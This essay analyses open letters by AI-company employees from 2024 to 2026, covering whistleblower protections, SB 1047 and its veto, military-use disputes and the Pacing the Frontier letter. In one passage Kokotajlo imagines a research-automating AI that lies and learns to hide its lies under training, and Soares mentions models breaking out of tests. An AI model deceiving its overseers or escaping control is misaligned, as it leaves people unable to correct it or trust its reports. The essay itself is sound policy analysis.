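By backing the bill, the employees also accepted its wording. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap modifications a criminal is most likely to make, although the original developer still had to consider later modifications when testing. Probably none of the signers would have written the definition that way.

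The June signers' larger compromise was over who could receive a warning. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they saw as a fair balance with companies' intellectual property. In June they had wanted employees to be free to warn the public as well. Under the bill, the engineer could give the Attorney General the whole pathogen test, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for giving any of it to a newspaper. The Attorney General would decide whether it was in the public interest to publish a complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed.

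The protection was narrower in other ways. It dealt with critical harm and breaches of the bill's safety rules, so it would usually not have protected an employee worried about inequality or misinformation, which the June letter lists as risks. Section 22607 does not mention former employees, who made up eight of the thirteen June signers. It also did not ban non-disparagement agreements, and one like OpenAI's, which already made an exception for government agencies, could probably have stayed in force.

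The bill also required each company to set up an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern. Directors would see the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that implicated them. This is less than the second principle of the June letter called for, because the company would run the process itself and no regulator or independent organisation would automatically receive the reports.

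In exchange, the signers would have gained legal requirements that a company could not quietly withdraw. The bill would have bound every developer of a covered model, including those that had never considered the four principles. It also largely avoided Joshua Achiam's objection about leaks, because the information would go to an official rather than onto the internet.

### The case against the bill

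Some employees of frontier AI companies supported the bill and others opposed it. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, had 228 signatures by mid-September, mostly from founders, investors, engineers and academics. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI signed it, as did a Google engineer and three people from Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, signed as a professor at New York University. Its signature count can't be compared with that of the employee statement, because anyone could sign through a web form and a few people appear twice.

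The opponents' best argument concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others can run and modify them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over what modified copies might do. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but published weights cannot be recalled, so a company's lawyers might well advise against publishing them. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, opponents of an earlier version predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and said that safety researchers depend on such models. The AI Alliance, an industry group, thought that start-ups would lose access to advanced models and have to rely more on proprietary ones.

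The final text made some allowances for developers who publish their models. They would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and they would not have been liable for harm to which their model had not materially contributed. But the bill would have stopped them from publishing a model if anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards and the model could then help kill thousands of people. Supporters thought this was right. Many opponents doubted that such models were coming soon, and if they were correct, the state would be giving up useful research for no benefit.

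Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the bill's "reasonable care" standard. He wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would later accept, and that the safest guess would be to do what everyone else did, so better safety methods would look like a legal risk. The bill's text partly supports his argument, because it would have required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar companies. But a superior protocol would have counted in a company's favour, and the comparison was only one of several considerations.

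Others thought California was regulating the wrong thing or acting too early. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, urged Newsom to "regulate use cases" rather than the release of open models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

Hardly anyone attacked the whistleblower clause, which was the part of SB 1047 closest to what employees had wanted in June and the part the companies fought least. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in long letters to lawmakers, and Kwon did not mention it in his.

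### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in his veto message he accepted much of the employees' argument (Newsom 2024). He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's central objection, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

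The first reason he gave was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

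In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to make changes. The two complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted a different kind of law, one that regulates systems by their use rather than their size. Newsom was also right that the $100 million minimum would have excluded models that cost less, whatever number of operations the agency chose.

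But regulating AI by how it is used works poorly against the dangers the employees had described. The same general-purpose model can answer customers' questions and help someone plan a cyberattack, and attackers will not register their use as high-risk. Mowshowitz made this objection in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that if companies develop such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on what users then do with them.

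On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a law that expanded the state's own study of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). SB 1047, by contrast, would have made the companies responsible for testing. Newsom gave no reason for rejecting the whistleblower clause, which his veto message did not mention. Legislators later put new whistleblower protections into SB 53, the bill's successor.

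## Why would insiders ask for a few precise things?

The signers' requests were small compared with their fears. Saunders told the Senate subcommittee that a company could plausibly build AGI, meaning AI that can do most jobs humans do, in as little as three years, and that nobody knew how to make such systems safe. Yet the letter he had signed dealt with contracts and reporting channels and did not ask for a halt.

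Insiders have five plausible reasons to ask for a few precise things. The company, official or legislature that a letter asks to act may have the power to grant a narrow request. Outsiders can check whether it did. The signers can argue for the request without revealing secrets, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on it. Employees also speak with the most authority about their own workplaces. Signers gave some of these reasons themselves, and the rest are inferences from what they did.

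### Leaving, complaining or staying silent

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside or outside (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work, though a loyal member may also say nothing and hope things improve. Complaints carry more weight when the organisation fears that the complainers will leave. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

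Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from the inside before he left. He told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times report that Mowshowitz quotes. Altman claimed to agree, but little changed, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that by August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". Safety researchers who left one at a time had none of the leverage that OpenAI's staff had when most of them threatened to quit together over Altman's firing. Each departure also left fewer people to object inside the company.

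Hirschman also saw that leaving does not always free people from an organisation's effects. A researcher who thinks OpenAI may cause a catastrophe is no safer after resigning. That researcher still has reason to criticise the company, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids it. Kokotajlo refused to sign one, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI quotes him as saying that he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He added that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say.

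In Hirschman's terms, the Right to Warn letter asked companies to make voice easier, both for people who had left and for those who stayed. This helps explain why it said so little about how companies should build AI. Someone can want the freedom to complain before knowing what the complaint will be, as Kokotajlo did. The other signers may have reasoned the same way, but that is an inference.

Research on whistleblowers suggests why a better internal complaints procedure would not have satisfied the employees who wrote these letters. In a 1998 article, Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared internal and external whistleblowers in 33 cases of people wrongfully fired for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had gone to outsiders tended to be more effective in changing their organisations, but they also suffered more extensive retaliation. Because everyone in the sample had been fired, the study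 doesn't show how often reporting leads to dismissal. But if reporting to outsiders achieves more and brings worse retaliation, it makes sense to ask for protection for it in particular.

People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with punishment. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, named several in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. One was that she and many colleagues wanted to be researchers and neutral experts rather than an advocacy group. Someone who feels this way would probably be more comfortable asking for a reporting channel than for a ban on training large models, though Barnes did not say so.

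### Testing the explanations

Saunders's requests help test whether signers asked for things the addressee had the power to do, because he addressed three audiences in under four months. In June he asked companies to change their contracts and reporting procedures. In August he asked California's politicians to enact a bill, and in September he asked senators for a law on outside testing. Each audience could do what he asked, at least in principle.

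Former OpenAI employees also chose their addressees carefully in 2025, when they opposed the company's plan to restructure. They and others addressed an open letter to California's attorney general, who supervises charities, and Fortune reported that they also shared it with OpenAI's nonprofit board. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge for permission to give their views on Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company.

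But an addressee's power does not explain why the June requests were so modest, because OpenAI also had the power to stop training its next model. The signers presumably considered what a company might accept too. In June 2024, asking for contract changes looked promising because OpenAI had already apologised for its own contracts. Lawrence Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he expected the company to "get around to clarifying" that former staff could keep their equity and speak. Saunders suggested that a company might gain from allowing criticism, since employees' praise "rings hollow" if they can only offer praise in public. Still, neither Saunders's commentary nor Jacob Hilton's post attributes the lack of larger demands to an expectation that companies would refuse them.

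There is much more direct evidence that the signers wanted outsiders to be able to check the result. Saunders wrote that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting the principles, and that trust is "a poor way to relate to any corporation". Hilton wanted a way to check the companies' existing promises, so asking for another promise that nobody could check would have been odd. Yet the signers also asked for a "culture of open criticism", which is very hard to check, and Saunders conceded that their demands were "principles, not laws" and would need more detail.

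The need to protect secrets probably influenced the choice too. Once Vox had published OpenAI's exit papers, the signers could point to documents that anyone could read. To show that a particular safety test had gone badly, they would have needed evidence covered by their confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo described his caution in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode from late 2024. Some people had advised him to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and criticise the company anyway, arguing that it would not dare to sue. He refused, partly because he feared a lawsuit and partly because he wanted to be the sort of person who obeys the law. He thought many others would report concerns to the government if this were legal, but not otherwise.

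That is a good reason to choose a case that needs no secrets, but the signers did not say it was why they chose theirs. Confidentiality also did not rule out every specific claim. Saunders told the senators in September that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. But a witness before Congress has a better excuse for speaking frankly than the signer of an open letter.

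Hilton was clearest that the letter was meant for people with different fears. He hoped "the FAccT, open source and catastrophic risk communities" would support it, as well as AI company employees, and he did not think the issues were specific to "any one flavor of risk or harm". A person could also want the channel without having a complaint to send through it, as Neel Nanda did when he signed. But most of the named signers came from safety or governance work, so their names are weak evidence that the request appealed to people who disagreed about the risks.

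Kokotajlo's collaboration with Dean Ball is better evidence. Ball, a think-tank researcher and well-known critic of SB 1047, doubted that anyone could write good rules for AI over the next few years and preferred that companies largely govern themselves. Kokotajlo had supported the bill and wanted to move decisions from the companies to the government. Yet the two wrote an article for TIME with four proposals. Frontier companies would disclose important new capabilities, publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, and publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and a law would protect whistleblowers.

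Ball considered the whistleblower protections essential because his preferred system had no government audits. If a company ignored its published safety plan, somebody inside would have to report it. Kokotajlo wanted the same protections, but he also wanted government inspectors and hoped that better information would help bring about stronger regulation.

On the podcast, Kokotajlo and Ball agreed on a position that left less room for public disclosure than the June letter had. Both favoured confidential reports to a government body, and Kokotajlo agreed with Ball that the law should not protect people who publish a company's intellectual property. Ball argued that an employee often can't prove a claim without revealing such material, so the proof should go to officials in private. People who disagree about the dangers can agree on the need for a reporting channel, but they may still disagree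 about who should receive the reports.

Readers react to a letter's reasons as well as its requests. Platformer predicted that the June letter would be a "Rorschach test," encouraging people who already feared AI and striking others as another warning without evidence. The signers opened with a list of risks that went as far as human extinction, which probably lost them some of the broad support their narrow requests might have won.

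Employees plausibly speak with most authority about their own workplaces, but this explanation is harder to support from what the signers said. Kokotajlo wrote in June that researchers were "some of the only people in a position to warn the public", but that is a claim to special knowledge of AI, which would justify a letter about the technology as much as one about contracts. The signers' knowledge of the workplace also varied. Daniel Ziegler told O'Brien of the Associated Press that he had not been afraid to speak up internally at OpenAI, but he had left in 2021 and could say little from experience about the company his co-signers described.

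The timing suggests a simpler reason for the focus on contracts. The signers probably saw that one narrow complaint had forced OpenAI to retreat within days, and asked for more of the same kind. Kokotajlo said on The Cognitive Revolution that he was surprised at how much the exit papers upset people. If he did not foresee that reaction, he can't have planned from the start to use contracts to win over the public.

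### Why lists stay short

An open letter needs signatures, and each extra demand gives people another reason not to sign. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who had circulated an open letter herself, called the open letter "a monument to compromise" in *If We Say Yes* (2024). She wrote that it ends up as either a minimal statement that everyone can accept or a maximal one that no signatory fully believes.

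Each added demand can reduce the number of people willing to sign a letter. Suppose that 80 percent of possible signers accept any given demand, that their opinions on different demands are independent, and that they sign only if they accept the whole list. A letter with one demand keeps 80 percent of them, one with two keeps 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), and one with four keeps about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

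Opinions on different demands are rarely independent. An employee who wants to ban non-disparagement agreements will probably also want an anonymous hotline. If the same 80 percent of employees accept every demand and the rest reject every demand, adding demands doesn't reduce the number of signatures. In an intermediate case, suppose half of the possible signers judge the letter as a whole, and 80 percent of them accept it. The other half judge each demand separately, with an 80 percent chance of accepting each one. With four demands, signers from the first half make up 40 percent of all possible signers and those from the second half about 20 percent, so roughly 60 percent sign.

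| Number of demands | Opinions independent | Half judge the letter as a whole | Everyone judges it as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 48% | 80% |

A demand can also attract some signers and repel others. Supporters of open source, for instance, would welcome a demand to publish model weights, but many people who worry about biological weapons would object to it. In the worst case, each of four demands puts off a different fifth of the possible signers, and only 20 percent are left. A group of like-minded safety researchers can therefore agree on a longer list than the broad coalition Hilton hoped for.

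Support also depends on which demands are on the list. Suppose 95 percent of people would accept each of three demands, but only 50 percent would accept a fourth. If their opinions on each demand are independent, 86 percent would accept the first three together, and 43 percent would accept all four. These figures are invented, but objections to the Right to Warn letter were similarly concentrated. Mowshowitz and Joshua Achiam both objected mainly to the disclosure of confidential information, which the fourth principle would have protected. Dropping that principle might have gained more support than dropping any other, but it would have removed the letter's only explicit promise not to punish employees who publish such information after private warnings have failed.

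Leaving a demand out can lose signatures too. Leopold Aschenbrenner did not sign the November 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees called on the board to resign. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, he agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. The calculation above leaves out people like him, who would sign only if the letter demanded more.

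The arithmetic also doesn't show that demands should be precise. It only favours short lists, which can still be vague. Four vague requests might well get more signatures than four precise ones, because readers can interpret a vague request however it suits them. The case for precision has to rest on what happens after people sign.

### Objections to narrow demands

A company can meet a precise demand and still change very little. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, pressed Kokotajlo and Ball on this. If a law made companies publish the document that sets out how their models should behave, he asked, what would stop a company from abolishing the document and training its models to please users instead? The company could even present the change as more democratic. Labenz also worried that companies would tell fewer of their own staff about new research, which would leave potential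 whistleblowers with nothing to report. Ball thought the companies were already becoming more secretive internally, partly for security reasons.

Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said that whistleblower protections were "definitely not a total solution", because a company might push out everyone likely to use them or exclude those people from important decisions. Ball put his hopes in the small number of people the companies could not do without. He guessed that there were about 250 of them and thought many probably had high integrity. He called this a bet, and it is not obviously a safe one, since an indispensable employee can also be loyal enough to stay silent.

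Vagueness would not solve the problem, because a company can satisfy a vague pledge without producing any document. With a precise demand, critics can at least compare the document with the request. AIWI did this with the policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in October 2024, and found it unclear how separate the process was from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. But the objection does show that a demand should specify the result as well as the procedure. For example, a hotline is harder to fake if the request says that its reports must reach someone the chief executive can't dismiss. The second Right to Warn principle came close to this by naming regulators and an independent organisation as recipients.

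Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the signers were talking about the wrong subject. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected details about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found people "worried about a piece of paper they signed". He wanted them to stand up and describe the dangers, whatever the consequences for themselves. "But what have they got to lose? Everything? Sure," he wrote, but he thought they had more to gain.

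This is a fair complaint about the letter's emphasis, but it separates procedure from danger too sharply. The employees who left OpenAI feared that a company run this way would overlook dangers later. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* pointed out that they had not discovered a secret, unsafe breakthrough. If the danger is a bad process, asking for a better one addresses it directly. Hammond's appeal to courage also works poorly as a general policy, because the public would then hear only from the few people willing to lose everything.

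Kokotajlo later gave an example that might have satisfied Hammond. Suppose a company is using an AI system to automate most of its research and discovers that the system is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would mean falling behind competitors, so someone suggests training the system with a penalty for every lie the company has caught, until it catches no more. This might make the system honest, or it might teach it to hide its lies better. Kokotajlo wanted employees to be able to take that judgement to a government body with technical expertise, rather than have a few people with large conflicts of interest make it in private.

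The example reveals no secrets and shows why a reporting channel could matter for safety. The signers could have included something like it in the June letter. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that he should probably write a blog post with ten such incidents, so he seems to have recognised that examples were missing.

A modest request can also make the signers seem less worried than they are. A reader might reasonably think that people who feared human extinction would ask for more than a hotline and a change to their contracts. And once a company has granted the request, it can treat the matter as closed. Several signers wanted much more and said so elsewhere. Saunders published a separate set of principles for the race to build AGI, and wrote in it that nobody yet knew how to control systems smarter than their supervisors. Kokotajlo told The Markup that even SB 1047 was not enough. This approach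 is sensible, because a group can limit a joint letter to what its members agree on while individuals add the rest under their own names. But few readers of a letter will look for what its signers have said elsewhere.

Kokotajlo's better answer was that if he could have only one set of requirements, he would choose transparency, because a society that knows what the companies are doing can later write more competent rules. This works only if there is enough time between the warnings and the danger. OpenAI began releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements six days after Vox reported on them, but almost eight months passed between SB 1047's introduction and its veto. On Saunders's shortest estimate, AGI could arrive by the autumn of 2027, which would leave time for only a few more attempts of that length.

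## Do precise demands cost a letter signatures?

Precise demands may reduce the number of signatures, but there is not enough evidence from the letters published so far to prove it. *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest, made a single loosely worded request to the US government in July 2026, and more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by the end of its first day. This is consistent with people signing more readily when a letter commits them to less. Yet in February and March nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which named two military uses of AI that their companies should refuse. The letters also differed in whether the signers' employers agreed with them, which may have mattered more than the wording.

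| Letter | Date | Addressee | Demands | Signers | Anonymous | Employers' stance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | 4 June 2024 | AI companies | Four, on contracts, reporting and retaliation | 13 | 46% | OpenAI non-committal | No company accepted the principles in its first reply |
| SB 1047 employee statement | 9 September 2024 | Governor Newsom | One: sign the bill | 113, later over 120 | Some | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic leaned in favour | Veto |
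| *Not for Private Gain* | April 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Two, with long lists of details | 10 former OpenAI staff among more than 30 people | None | OpenAI was proposing the plan | OpenAI said its nonprofit would keep control |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | One: keep refusing two military uses | Nearly 900 | About half | OpenAI said it shared both limits | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
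| Google staff letter | 27 April 2026 | Google's chief executive | One: refuse all classified military work | Over 580, later about 1,000 | Unknown | Google opposed | Google confirmed its deal the next day |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | US government | One: support building tools to slow AI | 1,134, later 1,324 | 24% | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Altman said he had raised the subject with the White House |

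A precise demand can also be a large one. Anyone could tell whether Google had refused all classified military work, but refusing would have cost the company a lot of business. The July request was much smaller but is much harder to check.

The most detailed demands came from the smallest group of insiders. In spring 2025, OpenAI planned to move control of its business from its nonprofit parent to a for-profit company. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to question OpenAI about the plan and stop it. The signers supplied 13 questions and listed six safeguards to preserve, including the cap on investors' profits. They also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

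*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports nine former OpenAI employees among the signers, but the letter names ten. The lower figure probably leaves out Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and was one of the letter's main authors. The ten included two of the Right to Warn signers, Kokotajlo and Hilton. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* explains that the two attorneys general had the power to block the deal. The letter's authors therefore needed a sound legal case more than they needed many signatures, and the small number of insiders is poor evidence that the detail discouraged people from signing.

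In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to restructure. The letter's lead authors helped organise a second one that August, which asked OpenAI for more transparency. Encode AI (2025), the advocacy group where two of the April signers worked, reported more than 100 signatures. The signers included public figures such as the actor Stephen Fry, so the rise is weak evidence of what former employees would accept.

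### Two military uses

"We Will Not Be Divided" grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In renegotiating the military's use of its model Claude, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies.

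The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They added that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

If Google's leaders expect OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, they have reason to think that refusing would lose Google a contract and prevent nothing, because the military would get the same service elsewhere. Refusing makes more sense if each company expects the other to refuse too. Employees who signed alongside colleagues at a rival could show executives that staff at both companies wanted the same thing, but not what the other company's executives would do, which mattered most.

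Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter's demand that leaders "continue to refuse" permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that each signer was a current employee but let people withhold their names, and about half did.

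Signatures came in quickly. Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of Thursday 26 February. By Saturday the figures were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by Monday they were 691 and 96, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Nolan put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March.

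Google supplied most of the names because it is much bigger. Axios put the workforce of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. By those figures, about one in 100 OpenAI employees had signed by Saturday, compared with about one in 350 at Google. OpenAI employees then added only three signatures by Monday, while Google employees added 118. OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, which gave its staff less reason to sign a letter urging it to refuse, though most of those willing to sign may already have done so.

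Some workers wanted more than the two limits and could sign other letters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes a statement that also called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to tell workers about their contracts with immigration agencies. Because that demand was kept separate, employees who cared only about military AI did not have to take a position on deportations. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits.

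### What Google and OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

On Friday 27 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses. With some exceptions, they let the military use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. They bar the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that other safeguards would cover the remaining cases. It said it would run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety filters and cleared staff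 involved, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also said that later changes to the law or to Pentagon policy would not loosen the limits.

The original clause on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger terms on 2 March. Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home, including by tracking them with personal data the government has bought. The addition matters because agencies can lawfully buy such data from brokers and analyse it with AI, according to legal experts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware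 and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

Two months later, on 27 April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, The Next Web reported. They worried that nobody at Google would know how the military was using its models, according to Quartz (2026). The next day, Google confirmed that it had agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, The Next Web reported.

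Those are almost exactly the two uses the February letter named, but "should not" is weaker than "shall not". Experts told Nolan that the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

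Neither company did what the signers asked, though OpenAI came closer. After 2 March its contract contained a real restriction on surveillance, but its restriction on weapons depended on the Pentagon's own rules. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that the rest might weaken these assurances. The February demand named the two uses precisely but did not specify what contract terms would count as refusing them. Both companies could therefore say they opposed the two uses while agreeing to terms that critics thought would permit them.

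A larger number of signatures didn't persuade Google either. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the April letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal. In 2018, a petition with thousands of names had helped persuade the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Former employees said that layoffs and tighter control of internal message boards had since weakened the staff.

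### One request to Washington

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. It is short, and Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

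akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signers. Stan (2026) gives the same total in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 did not. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and a handful came from smaller companies. According to Simon Willison, the total had risen to 1,324 by early August.

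No earlier employee letter had such senior signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their company in public, whereas those who signed the June 2024 letter were accusing it of silencing people.

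The list also includes people who had opposed earlier requests. Joshua Achiam, who had objected in 2024 that the Right to Warn letter would license leaks, and Dean Ball, a well-known critic of SB 1047 who now works at OpenAI, both signed in July. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Achiam commented that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

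Other signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Sawyer and Gao could sign the same letter because it left open whether anyone should use the tools once they existed.

People who sign a broadly worded request may not agree on whether the government has done what they asked. Suppose the government pays for a small project on measuring how much computing power a foreign data centre uses, and sends two officials to a conference about it. That counts as support for an international effort to develop technical tools, so a government spokesman could say that it had granted the request. Gao would probably think that almost nothing had happened, and the wording of the request would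 not show which of them was right. The request that Newsom sign SB 1047 avoided this problem because anyone could check whether he had signed it.

### "Pace" or "stop"

Mowshowitz considered the letter close to ideal. He thought that saying more would have lost it some signers or the companies' support. He singled out the word "pace", which has fewer unwelcome associations than "pause" or "shutdown", and the decision to ask for preparation rather than action. Someone who thinks it is too early for a slowdown can still want the means to carry one out. He also defended the choice to avoid describing the worst dangers, since this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of them.

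Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, went through the text clause by clause and found most of it too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a more than 90 percent chance. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once.

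He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A policymaker might take it to mean models that break out of tests and hack other companies, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He doubted that the letter's "security measures" and "oversight" would help against AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. He wanted to replace that clause with a plain statement that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad that the letter existed and praised its frankness about automated research.

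Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He also found the opening sentence too soft, and he preferred Soares's version of the later clause. But he thought that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and right. The two also disagreed about the letter's description of its request as building on existing work to monitor new models. Soares saw this as a pretence that the companies had matters under control, while Mowshowitz saw it as a way to interest the White House by presenting the request as a continuation of its own policy.

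There is some evidence that fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that she was not in favour of stopping and that this was the first such letter she had found reasonable. But Soares was asking only for the option to stop, and Sawyer's reason for signing, that a plan is better than a panic, supports that option just as well. Only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a public comment, too few to show how the rest would have reacted.

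It is also unclear whose objections kept the wording soft. Soares assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over it, and Altman's remark confirms that at least OpenAI had a say. Perhaps most employees would have signed a blunter text but OpenAI would not have endorsed it. The softer wording would then have gained signatures indirectly, through an endorsement that made it safe and even respectable for staff to sign. An organiser who didn't need the companies' approval could be blunter.

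The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the Right to Warn letter cited, asked nothing specific of executives. Its single sentence called reducing that risk "a global priority", and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, TIME reported at the time. The next year, OpenAI and Google both opposed a bill that would have required particular safety measures. Whether executives sign seems to depend heavily on how much a text would oblige their companies to do. The connection may be weaker for ordinary employees, who don't answer for the company's costs.

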